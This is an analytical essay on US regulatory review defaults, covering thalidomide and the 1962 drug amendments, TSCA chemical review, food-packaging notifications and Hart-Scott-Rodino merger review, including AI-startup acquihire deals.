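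The FDA never rejected thalidomide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in a 2024 article that the agency was still reviewing the drug when news of the birth defects arrived, and saw no reason to think it wouldn't eventually have approved it. Kelsey's own account partly supports this, since she described her worry about pregnancy as largely theoretical. The delay still kept the drug off the market until the evidence arrived. Under the 60-day default, that delay depended on somebody finding real deficiencies and writing them down every two months. The effort was worthwhile because withdrawing a drug after approval was, in Kelsey's words, "quite a tedious procedure."

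### How thalidomide reached patients anyway

Richardson-Merrell did not need the FDA's permission to give thalidomide to doctors for research. The 1938 Act allowed companies to distribute unapproved drugs for testing and, as Swann explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*, did not set detailed rules for overseeing the tests. The company used the exemption to promote the drug. Its salespeople told doctors that approval was close, and told some that they didn't need to bother much with records.

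According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, over 1,200 doctors gave more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. An opinion piece in HuffPost gives the number of doctors as 1,267.

The accounts disagree about how many deformed infants were linked to the trial. The encyclopedia says that 17 of the pregnant trial patients later reported having deformed infants. Kelsey, who was at the FDA when it investigated, remembered ten cases from the trial supplies and seven or more from tablets that the mothers had obtained overseas. Her account is probably more accurate. The true number may be higher on either account, since some parents did not report their cases and nobody counted the miscarriages and stillbirths.

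FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the U.S. market by holding up Richardson-Merrell's application, but patients were getting the drug from doctors all along, and the FDA did not know how widely it had been distributed. The company sent its first warning, in December 1961, to only the 30 or 40 investigators named in its application. The FDA asked for the full list of doctors in April 1962 and then had to send inspectors to more than 1,000 of them.

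### What the 1962 amendments changed

The story reached the newspapers in July 1962 and revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass. Congress adopted the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. They ended automatic approval, so a company now needed explicit approval from the FDA, and they lengthened the nominal review period to 180 days. They also required proof from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, whereas the 1938 Act had required evidence only of safety.

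The amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 also closed the route by which thalidomide had reached patients. A company had to file an IND, the application to begin human trials, before giving a drug to anyone. It also had to name its investigators and report alarming side effects immediately. Patients had to consent to taking an unapproved drug. Senator Jacob Javits added this requirement at the last minute, after the FDA's survey of doctors showed that many patients hadn't known they were taking one.

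The trial rules addressed the thalidomide case more directly than the new default did. William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, two drug researchers quoted in the Cato article, thought the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the US market, because of the kind of rodent laboratories would have used to test it.

### The fall in new drugs

Far fewer new drugs reached American patients after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman found in a 1973 evaluation of the 1962 drug amendments that companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Other new products, such as new combinations of existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94.

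Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate that, without the 1962 amendments, new drugs would have kept appearing at roughly the old rate. He attributed the shortfall to the law. He then tested whether the missing drugs were mostly ineffective. If the old system had let many ineffective drugs onto the market, doctors would have tried them and stopped prescribing them, so drugs introduced after 1962 should have kept their sales better than earlier drugs had. Peltzman found little sign of this. He concluded that patients had lost far more in useful drugs than they had saved on ineffective ones, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

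William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared drug availability in the United States and Britain and popularised the term "drug lag" for the difference. Of the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Some American companies began to launch drugs abroad first. They could not export unapproved drugs from the United States, so they set up production in other countries.

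Critics of this work pointed out that companies were introducing more than 50 new chemical entities a year at the end of the 1950s, and that the number was already falling before the amendments took effect. An average of 44 a year for 1959 to 1962 does not show the decline within those four years.

New drugs also became scarcer in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas used Britain as a comparison to estimate how much of the US decline would have happened without the amendments. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the US decline would have matched Britain's without the amendments, then US regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries, or thalidomide may have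 made everyone more careful. Britain is an imperfect comparison because it set up its own drug safety committee in 1963.

The strongest objection to blaming the new default is the proof-of-efficacy rule, because controlled trials of effectiveness take years whether the regulator's silence at the end means approval or refusal. Wardell and his colleagues later surveyed 46 companies and found a large apparent drop in the mid-1960s in the number of compounds that American firms started testing in people. They thought new data were needed to work out how much of the drop the amendments had caused. Those compounds were years away from a marketing application, so the new default could have reduced their number only by discouraging companies in advance, and the cost of the trials is a simpler explanation.

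The old 60-day limit on reviews also constrained the FDA less than it appeared to. At the end of the 1950s, reviews took about seven months on average, more than three times the limit, presumably because reviewers restarted the review period for other drugs as Kelsey did for thalidomide. The amendments formalized a power to delay that the FDA already had in practice.

Peltzman's view of the older drugs was probably too favourable. The 1962 amendments led the FDA to re-examine products it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. The law probably still kept some good drugs from patients. But the drop from 42 new drugs a year to 16 is a poor estimate of that loss, and an even worse estimate of how much the change in default contributed to it.

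### Industrial chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) set up a notify-and-wait system for new industrial chemicals. A company had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice 90 days before making or importing a new chemical. The Act did not require companies to test a chemical before filing, so the agency often had to judge it by its structure and by comparison with similar chemicals.

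The Lautenberg Act of 2016 reversed the default. The EPA must now make a formal finding on the risk of every new chemical before production can start. If it finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. Otherwise, the EPA issues an order that sets conditions, such as protective equipment for workers or limits on releases to water, or that forbids production until the company does more tests. The agency can extend the 90-day review to 180 days. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company has to keep waiting.

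Before the switch, the EPA made risk determinations on about 20% of filings and dropped the rest from review, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The agency says that having to decide every case increased its workload about fivefold.

The EPA also restricts a much larger share of chemicals under the new law. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*, covering roughly the programme's first 25 years, reports that about 10% of 32,000 notices ended in restrictions, required testing, or withdrawal by a company that expected regulation. Under the new law, the EPA had completed 2,267 notices by April 2025. It allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and it blocked 23, though a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders in 2024. Companies withdrew the other 466 notices. By a roughly similar count, about two-thirds of notices now end in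 a restriction, a block or a withdrawal, although some companies will have withdrawn for reasons other than expected regulation.

The EPA was getting stricter before Congress acted. Its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* gives yearly counts of consent orders, rules requiring notice before a chemical is put to a new use, and notices withdrawn in the face of regulation. For fiscal 2013 to 2015 these total 652, equal to about 35% of the 1,883 premanufacture notices, although some of the rules may concern notices from earlier years.

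The figures since 2016 also vary widely under the same law. The EPA restricted or blocked 23% of the chemicals on which it made a finding in fiscal 2019, and 81% in fiscal 2023. The change of administration in 2021 explains only part of the difference. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell puts the share that the EPA regulated in some way at 84% in fiscal 2025, when a Republican administration was in office for most of the year. How the agency interprets "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" seems to matter about as much as the default.

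### Longer reviews and fewer filings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically finished within 90 days in less than 10% of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022. GAO (2023) blamed part of the delay on poor workforce planning. The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group, counted 446 notices under review in January 2026. Of these, 409 were more than 90 days old and 307 had been open for at least a year.

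There is no equally good figure for the years before 2016. Most companies could start production after 90 days because the EPA had dropped their cases, but difficult chemicals took longer even then. According to EPA (2016), the review periods for about 200 chemicals were already suspended when the law changed on 22 June 2016. The agency had told the companies that it planned an order or needed more information, and they had "voluntarily" suspended the review period while they negotiated. These companies had little to gain from the right to start production when the period ended, since they could expect an order if they let it run out.

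Those cases, and about 115 others still within their 90 days, had to meet the new standard, so the EPA began with a backlog. By the American Chemistry Council's count, open premanufacture notices grew from 204 in January 2021 to 361 in June 2023.

Some of the waiting is due to the companies rather than the EPA. Of the 427 notices open in April 2025, 136 were pending because the company either owed the EPA information or had not yet signed an order.

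The queue would have grown faster if filings had not fallen sharply. The table leaves out fiscal 2016 to 2018 because they were a transition period.

| Yearly average | Fiscal 2010–2015 | Fiscal 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices | 617 | 179 |
| Applications for the low-volume exemption | 430 | 247 |
| Notices that production or import had begun | 382 | 133 |

A higher fee, as well as the new default, may have reduced filings. Premanufacture notices fell gradually from 589 in fiscal 2015 to 371 in fiscal 2018, then dropped by more than half to 178 in fiscal 2019. The EPA had raised its standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, at the start of that fiscal year. A higher fee particularly discourages speculative filings, which used to be common. Between 1979 and June 2016, companies filed 40,151 premanufacture notices but reported starting production only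 14,206 times. However, the number of chemicals that entered production fell by almost two-thirds, so the missing filings were not all speculative.

Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process* reports that, according to the EPA, its appropriations for chemical regulation stayed flat for the first six and a half years of the new law. The article also says the inspector general began investigating after complaints that managers were pressing staff to put deadlines ahead of possible risks. If the complaints were right, reviewers still faced deadline pressure under the new law, even though a chemical could no longer go ahead just because the EPA missed a deadline.

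GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 reported delays. Eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, and ten said it had cost them money. The sample was not representative, and GAO did not independently check the companies' claims.

Six of them said that delays favoured existing chemicals over new ones. The 1976 Act left tens of thousands of chemicals on the market without a review, and a customer who can't get a new chemical will probably keep using an old one. The delay does harm if the new chemical would have been safer. The EPA's statistics show how many chemicals it restricted, but not how this affected workers, rivers or consumers, so they don't show whether the switch made people safer.

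### The low-volume exemption

A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption from the full review. The EPA still assesses the chemical, but the review period is 30 days. The exemption covers only the company that applied. Exemption applications fell much less than premanufacture notices did, and in fiscal 2024 there were 234 applications and 167 notices. Companies may have switched to the cheaper exemption for small products, but that can't explain most of the drop in notices, because exemption applications fell too.

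After 2016, the EPA's regulations still allowed a company to treat its exemption as approved if it heard nothing within 30 days. In January 2025, the EPA began to require its explicit approval before production.

The change may have made little practical difference, since the agency was already examining these applications closely. It denied none of the about 300 it completed in fiscal 2019 and 119 of the about 300 it completed in fiscal 2022. Exemption reviews now run late as well, according to the *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, which put the total backlog at 571 cases on 1 June 2026, down slightly from 584 in January.

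### The 2026 reform bills

House Republicans released draft amendments to TSCA in January 2026. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a law firm's comparison, dates the Senate committee's draft to 26 February. Borst (2026) reported in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that the House version would make it harder for the EPA to ask for more time.

The House draft does not go as far as the 1976 default. It would require the EPA to explain any missed deadline in writing, according to a summary published by Hill Heat (2026). That is a weak penalty for an agency that already misses most of its deadlines and refunds the fees. The draft would also have the agency consider how likely a risk is, given the uses the manufacturer has named, and try to prioritize lower-risk chemicals.

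The Senate draft would sort chemicals into tiers for review and use outside assessors, according to ChemLinked's *U.S. Senate Committee Examines Discussion Draft for TSCA Fee Reauthorization* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Bergeson & Campbell, a supporter told the Senate committee in March that the new-chemicals process "is broken" but that the draft would keep the 2016 safety protections.

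Beveridge & Diamond noted that by midyear nobody had formally introduced either draft. As the midterm elections approached, Congress put the amendments off and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). After the elections, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but probably wouldn't change much else (2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*).

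### Food packaging and the 120-day notification

The law on food packaging switched from premarket approval to notify-and-wait review. Substances in plastic wrap or a can lining can migrate into food, and the law treats those that do as food additives. Before the switch, a company had to petition the FDA for a regulation permitting the use. The statute gave the FDA 180 days to decide, but the agency was short of staff and money, and petitions took two to four years on average. A faster exemption was available only if the substance would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet.

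Congress replaced most petitions with notifications in 1997. A company now sends the FDA the identity of the substance, its intended use and the evidence that it is safe. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the notification takes effect on day 121 unless the agency objects in writing within 120 days. Another firm, Steptoe, points out that the FDA only declines to object to a notification and does not officially "approve" it. The FDA's *Food Additives* (2002), the rule that set out the details, made notification the primary route but kept petitions for some cases, such as uses that would add a relatively large amount of a substance to the diet.

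This switch is the cleanest of the three in one respect, because the safety standard did not change. A notification must still show that a use is safe by the standard the FDA applies to additives put directly into food. The company therefore still has to prove safety, even though it can now proceed if the FDA does not object in time.

The nominal wait fell from years to four months. Some companies wait longer because the FDA can declare a notification incomplete in a deficiency letter, which in effect extends its review. It can also ask a company to withdraw a poor filing. At a training event covered by Packaging World, two FDA officials advised companies to send better applications the first time if they wanted to avoid interrupting the review period. Kelsey had delayed thalidomide in the same way 40 years earlier, by finding its application incomplete.

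The number of notifications is hard to compare with the number of petitions. The FDA had assigned numbers to more than 2,000 notifications by the early 2020s, or about 100 a year. But a petition led to a regulation that any manufacturer could rely on, whereas a notification covers only the manufacturer or supplier it names. Some notifications are therefore repeats, because two companies that make the same substance now each need their own. The total also includes older cases, because the FDA converted many pending petitions into notifications when the programme started in early 2000.

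The new default doesn't fully explain the shorter waits either. Congress made the programme conditional on funding, which is why it started more than two years after the law passed. The FDA also no longer had to write and publish a regulation for every substance. Even so, a reduction from several years to a few months is too large to dismiss, and the written standard was not lowered.

The law allowed companies to treat the FDA's silence as permission, but customers didn't necessarily accept it as readily. Peter Reed, who was preparing a notification for a chemical company, told Packaging World that its customers would not buy a new papermaking additive "unless the FDA approves it" through the notification process. The buyers wanted an approval, but would accept a notification that the FDA had not objected to.

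Nobody has measured whether the quicker reviews let more harmful substances through, but the case of PFAS suggests that mistakes can come to light slowly. The FDA had allowed several of these persistent fluorinated chemicals, through notifications, for use in grease-resistant paper wrappers. Later studies raised concerns that some of them build up in the body. Manufacturers agreed in 2020 to phase those out voluntarily, and in January 2025 the FDA declared 35 PFAS notifications no longer effective. GAO had reported in *Food Safety* that the FDA lacked specific legal authority to make companies hand over the information it needs to reassess a substance already on the market.

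## US merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR Act) lets companies go ahead with large mergers and acquisitions if the reviewing agency raises no objection in time. Congress set the same default for new chemicals that year but ended it 40 years later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) review the deals. Unlike a maker of food packaging, the merging companies don't have to prove that what they propose is harmless.

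### Why Congress wanted notice before closing

The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, but before 1976 most companies did not have to tell the government about a deal in advance. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often completed mergers that raised serious concerns before the agencies had time to study them. The agencies then had to sue after the fact, and even when they proved that a merger was unlawful, courts often would not unwind it.

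The natural gas company El Paso's 1957 purchase of a potential rival, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, is a standard example of how hard mergers are to undo. The DOJ sued the same year, but El Paso did not give up the pipeline until 1974, after 17 years of litigation. Merged companies close plants, combine their staff and share their secrets, so a court can't easily recreate two competitors. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, this high cost of reversal strengthens the case for deciding before a merger closes.

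### From the filing to the courtroom

The Act covers acquisitions of assets or voting stock above a value that the FTC adjusts each year in line with economic growth. The threshold for deals closing on or after 17 February 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026). Filing fees run from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the value of the deal. For deals worth up to about $535 million, the companies generally have to file only if they are also large enough. Saul Ewing's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Increases* (2026) puts the size thresholds at $267.8 million in sales or assets for one side and $26.8 million for the other. Above that deal value, the size of the companies doesn't matter.

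In most cases the buyer and the seller both file, and their complete filings start a 30-day wait. The wait is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares, and for sales out of bankruptcy. Both agencies read the filings, but only one may investigate. If neither sees a problem, they can grant early termination, which lets the companies close the deal at once. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may close the deal when the wait ends.

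An agency that wants a closer look must issue a second request, a demand for internal documents and data, before the wait ends. Companies often need months to answer it, and they can't close the deal in the meantime. Once both sides have "substantially complied", the agency has another 30 days, or 10 for a cash tender offer. As with the first wait, the companies may close if the agency doesn't act by the end of that period. Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Revised Thresholds and Filing Fees for HSR Filings* describes the agency's options at this point as letting the deal proceed or trying to block it in court.

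The DOJ has always had to argue its whole case before a federal judge. The FTC traditionally asked a judge only for a preliminary injunction, which would hold the deal while the agency tried the case before its own administrative tribunal. Companies usually gave up a deal if the judge granted the injunction, because few buyers and lenders will wait for the administrative trial. WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) explains how the FTC changed its approach in December 2025, when it sued to stop Henkel, the maker of Loctite adhesives, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails for $725 million. The FTC asked a federal court for a permanent injunction and did not start an administrative case. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called this the new norm, according to ION Analytics, and says it avoids the constitutional objections that companies have raised against the in-house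 tribunal.

The trial began on 13 July 2026, and the judge granted the injunction on 14 August (Cooley, *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel's Acquisition of Liquid Nails*, 2026). The FTC therefore needed about eight months in court after finishing its own review. Under the new approach, the FTC has to prove its full case to a judge, whereas to get a preliminary injunction it mainly had to show that it was likely to win later.

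The FTC doesn't always succeed when it sues to block a merger. In March 2025 it sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR, which owned the medical coatings company Biocoat, from buying Biocoat's competitor Surmodics. A judge ruled against the agency, although the companies had by then agreed to sell part of Biocoat's business.

### How 30 days becomes ten months

Companies can extend the review themselves. If the agency still has questions near the end of the first 30 days, the buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days. This restarts the 30-day period, and the buyer pays no new fee the first time. The extra month may settle the agency's doubts, and it costs much less than complying with a second request.

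A company that has received a second request usually also signs a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal for an agreed period after it has complied. Under the FTC's model agreement, the wait is 60 to 90 days, compared with 30 under the statute. Companies can refuse to sign, but an agency that runs out of time may sue, and an extension gives the companies a chance to negotiate a settlement. The chemical companies that "voluntarily" suspended their EPA reviews before 2016 were in much the same position.

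Few deals get that far. According to the agencies' report, companies notified them of 2,006 transactions in the year to September 2025. The agencies could legally issue a second request in 1,944 of these.

| Fiscal 2025 | Transactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies could have issued a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| One agency opened an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |

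About 90% of the deals passed without an initial investigation, and about 98% without a second request. Nearly all companies waited at most 30 days, or about 60 if they withdrew and refiled. Some waited less because the agencies granted early termination in 265 of the 911 transactions whose parties asked for it, or 29%. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back* puts the usual rate at 73–81%. The agencies had suspended early termination in February 2021 and brought it back in March 2025, so the fiscal year includes several months in which they granted few or none.

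For the remaining 2%, the best-known source is a tracker that the law firm Dechert has kept since 2011. It covers "significant" investigations, meaning those that end in a settlement, a lawsuit, an abandoned deal or a public statement from the agency. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a paper from the software trade group ACT | The App Association, cites Dechert's average of 12.3 months for 2025, up from 8.1 months in earlier years. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports a lower average of 9.9 months, with a median of 10.8, for investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. Dechert advises companies to allow about 10 months for the review and another 6 to 12 if they want to be able to fight in court.

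The two statutory waits add up to only 60 days, so companies spend most of those ten months preparing the filing, answering the second request and waiting out agreed extensions. As with the FDA's device reviews, the figures don't show how much of the time companies took was needed to answer the agency's questions. The DOJ is trying to reduce that time with a new optional procedure. Companies first hand over the documents on the issues most likely to decide the case, and about five weeks later the department decides whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation.

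Dechert's averages are based on few cases, with only nine in the first half of 2026, and leave out investigations that an agency drops without comment. Akin (2026), another law firm that tracks review times, notes that the agencies publicise the outcomes of relatively few second requests. It saw the recent improvement in review times first in deals that closed without an agency statement, so the typical second request may take less time than the published averages.

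The App Association argues that months of delay are especially harmful in AI, where companies need data, staff and computing power quickly, and that delay can prevent innovation altogether. That could be true of the few deals that get a second request, but it seems unlikely to apply to the other 98% unless companies drop plans because they fear getting one.

### Who gets a full review

The agencies concentrate on the largest deals. In fiscal 2025 they issued second requests in four of the 19 transactions worth more than $10 billion and in four of the 542 worth less than $300 million. Size is a convenient guide because a big deal can affect more customers, but a small deal may combine the only two competitors in a town or in a narrow line of products.

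The agencies count 18 enforcement actions in the year. Two concerned deals that had not been reported under the Act. The other 16 equal about 0.8% of the 1,944 deals reported that year, though the comparison is approximate because some of the companies had filed in an earlier year. According to the FTC, the agencies took 32 actions in 2024, which is about 1.6% on the same rough measure.

Only five of the agencies' 18 merger actions in 2025 began as contested lawsuits. Five more ended in settlements, the companies abandoned four deals, and they restructured the other four after the DOJ raised concerns. The need to go to court therefore limits the agencies less than it might seem. A buyer facing a year of litigation may prefer to sell a factory or drop the deal, even if it thinks it would win.

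The low rate of challenges doesn't show how many harmful mergers the agencies miss, but studies of completed mergers give some indication. The economists Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman examined more than 100 mergers in US packaged consumer goods and found that prices rose by about 1.5% on average, with large differences between deals. This suggests that the agencies let through some mergers that raised prices noticeably and many that had little effect or lowered them. However, supermarket goods have unusually good price data, and the results may not carry over to hospitals or software.

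### The 2021 surge and the warning letters

The number of reported transactions more than doubled from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021. A premarket approval agency would have built up a queue. The merger agencies raised the number of second requests from 48 to 66, but the share of deals that received one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. In fiscal 2022, with filings still above 3,000, they issued only 47, or 1.6%. The extra deals may have been less worrying than usual, since cheap credit prompted many of them. But the pattern is what one would expect from an agency with limited staff working under a notify-and-wait rule.

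In August 2021 the FTC began sending letters to some companies whose waiting period was about to end before the agency had finished investigating their deal. It told them that the investigation was still open, that it might later decide the deal was unlawful, and that if they closed anyway, they did so at their own risk.

The letters added nothing to the FTC's powers and did not change the legal position of the companies that received them. Under the Act, an agency that takes no action during the waiting period can still sue later, and merging companies get no safe harbour of the kind that US national security review gives to foreign investors. But the letters could make buyers and lenders nervous, and critics objected that the FTC was creating doubt about deals without giving any reason to think them harmful.

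Suing years later is also difficult. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and let both go through. In 2020 it sued, alleging that Facebook had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly in personal social networking. By the time of the trial, the services of Meta (as Facebook is now called), TikTok and YouTube had come to resemble each other, so the judge rejected the FTC's definition of the market. An article published by the National Association of Attorneys General points out that this later convergence can't show how competition would have developed if Instagram had stayed independent.

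Clearance by one agency doesn't prevent other plaintiffs from suing. In 2026 several states sued to block the merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery after the DOJ had investigated it for eight months and publicly explained why it would not object.

### The dispute over the filing form

Reviewers have only 30 days to find the few problematic deals among 2,000, so they rely heavily on the information in the first filing. The FTC rewrote the form for the first time in decades, and the new version took effect on 10 February 2025. It asked companies to describe the reasons for the deal, the markets in which they compete with or supply each other, and their ownership in more detail. Many companies hurried to file before the change. Reported transactions rose to 213 in February 2025 and dropped to 75 in March.

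The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over the FTC's revised premerger notification form. On 12 February 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck it down (Morrison Foerster, 2026). By the FTC's own account, the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing (National Law Review, *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form*, 2026). The judge found that the agency had not backed up its claim that the extra information the form required was "necessary and appropriate" for detecting unlawful mergers.

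The FTC appealed. According to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), it argued that the Chamber had no standing to sue. It also said the judge had used the wrong test by demanding evidence of an actual harmful merger that the new form would have prevented. The agencies still maintain that the nearly 50-year-old form doesn't give them enough information about modern mergers.

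The FTC has a point that it would struggle to list the mergers it missed, because nobody investigates a merger that looked harmless on the old form. The companies' argument is also strong. About 98% of them have to pay for information that never leads to a second request, and the agencies can already demand as much information as they like from the other 2%. The year in which the new form applied doesn't settle the dispute. The share of filings that led to second requests fell in fiscal 2025, but a new administration took over in the middle of that year.

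The appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while it considers the case, so the old form came back into use in March 2026. The FTC still accepts the new form from companies that choose it (Bromley, English and Todaro, 2026, *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial*). Later that month the agencies asked the public how to improve the form, and the FTC is considering a new rule whatever the outcome of the appeal.

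### What happened when small mergers no longer had to file

In December 2000 Congress raised the main filing threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. Reported transactions fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, though the end of the dot-com boom explains part of the drop. Companies no longer had to notify the agencies of the newly exempt deals, but those deals still had to comply with antitrust law, and the agencies could still sue over them.

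In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used this change to measure the effect of notification. He compared mergers within an industry to mergers across industries, before and after 2001, separately for newly exempt deals and for larger ones that still had to file. A general change in the economy should have affected the larger deals as well, and a general change among small companies should have affected small mergers both within and across industries.

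Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals, but Wollmann found no comparable rise among the larger ones. He concluded that companies were responding to the lack of scrutiny. If so, the notification rule had been deterring mergers that never appeared in agency statistics, and the share of filings that agencies challenge greatly understates the effect of the review.

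The study counts mergers but doesn't measure prices, so it can't show how many of the additional mergers harmed customers. Industry codes are also a crude test of competition, since two dental suppliers at opposite ends of the country have the same code but may share no customers. Wollmann later looked at purchases of dialysis clinics, where local competition is easier to observe. The FTC often intervened in reportable deals that would have left patients with little choice, but hardly ever in similar deals that were exempt from reporting. He linked the resulting concentration to worse care, including more hospital stays.

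### Buying a rival's drug to stop its development

A large company may buy a small one to end a project that would have competed with its own product. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for this practice in the drug industry in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). The industry suits such a study because databases track each project through laboratory work and trials, even if the drug never reaches the market.

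The data covered more than 16,000 drug projects. The researchers treated a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug for the same kind of illness that worked by the same mechanism. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were about 23% less likely than non-overlapping ones to continue in development. The gap was larger when the buyer faced little competition or its patents had many years left, which is when a new rival would have cost it the most.

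To estimate how common killer acquisitions were, the researchers assumed that the buyer stopped the project at once in some overlapping purchases, and that development in the rest went on at the same rate as in non-overlapping purchases. On that assumption, 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions. They also found that overlapping deals were unusually common just below the value at which companies would have had to notify the agencies, and that buyers stopped a larger share of the projects in those deals than in deals just above it. This suggests that some companies chose or priced deals to avoid review.

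The study's data don't reveal buyers' motives. A company with two similar drugs may sensibly drop the less promising one, although that alone makes it hard to explain why terminations vary with competition and patent life. The comparison around the threshold also relies on fairly few deals. Even where buyers did kill projects, the overall harm is uncertain, because the hope of selling to a large company persuades some investors to fund new drugs.

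A lower threshold would bring more such deals to the agencies' attention, but also many harmless ones. In 2025, the agencies sent second requests in fewer than 1% of reported deals under $300 million, so notification alone might not change much. Wollmann's results suggest that notification would still deter some companies.

### Fines for closing early or not filing

Some companies also break the rule outright, either by closing a deal without filing or by filing but taking control of the target before the wait is over, which lawyers call gun-jumping. In 2025 the maximum penalty for either was $53,088 a day. The agencies find violations through the business press and tips from competitors, customers and suppliers. They generally don't seek a fine for a first mistake if the company promptly files late and explains itself. They received 31 such late filings in fiscal 2025 and brought three penalty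 cases.

One of the three cases concerned the oil producers XCL, Verdun and EP Energy. Verdun had agreed to buy EP for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC's complaint, EP let Verdun and its sister company XCL take over important parts of EP's daily operations before the waiting period ended. The companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4% of the deal's price, and a court entered the judgment in February 2026.

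Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, bought JC Medical one day before it agreed to buy JenaValve for $945 million. According to the FTC, JenaValve and JC Medical were the two companies closest to US approval for a new kind of replacement valve. Edwards notified the agencies of the JenaValve deal, and the FTC persuaded a court to stop it. Edwards had not filed for the JC Medical purchase. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for that omission, and JC Medical's seller, Genesis MedTech, agreed to pay $2 million, in what the FTC describes as the largest penalty ever for failing to file.

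The largest possible fine, more than $650 million, is in a case the DOJ brought against the investment firm KKR in January 2025. The DOJ alleged that KKR had altered documents in some filings, withheld others and in some instances not filed at all. The case was still pending when the agencies issued their report.

### AI deals that license the technology and hire the staff

Since 2024 large technology companies have obtained much of the value of some AI start-ups without buying them. In these deals, which lawyers call reverse acquihires, the large company licenses the start-up's technology and hires its founders and many of its engineers, while the start-up continues to exist as a legal entity.

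The first prominent example was Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024. Less than a year earlier, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. According to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring of its staff. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, much as it would have after a sale. Three months later Amazon made a similar deal with Adept AI, and Adept's founders and about two-thirds of its staff left for Amazon. In July 2025 Google licensed the technology of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its founders and research team. The largest deal came in December 2025, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion licence from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired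 Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross.

As Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains, these deals may fall outside the Act because it covers acquisitions of "assets or stock". Hiring a company's employees is not an acquisition of either. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but Groq's licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may still license its technology to others. Meta used a variant with the data company Scale AI in June 2025. It hired the chief executive and paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, reportedly in non-voting shares, which the Act does not cover.

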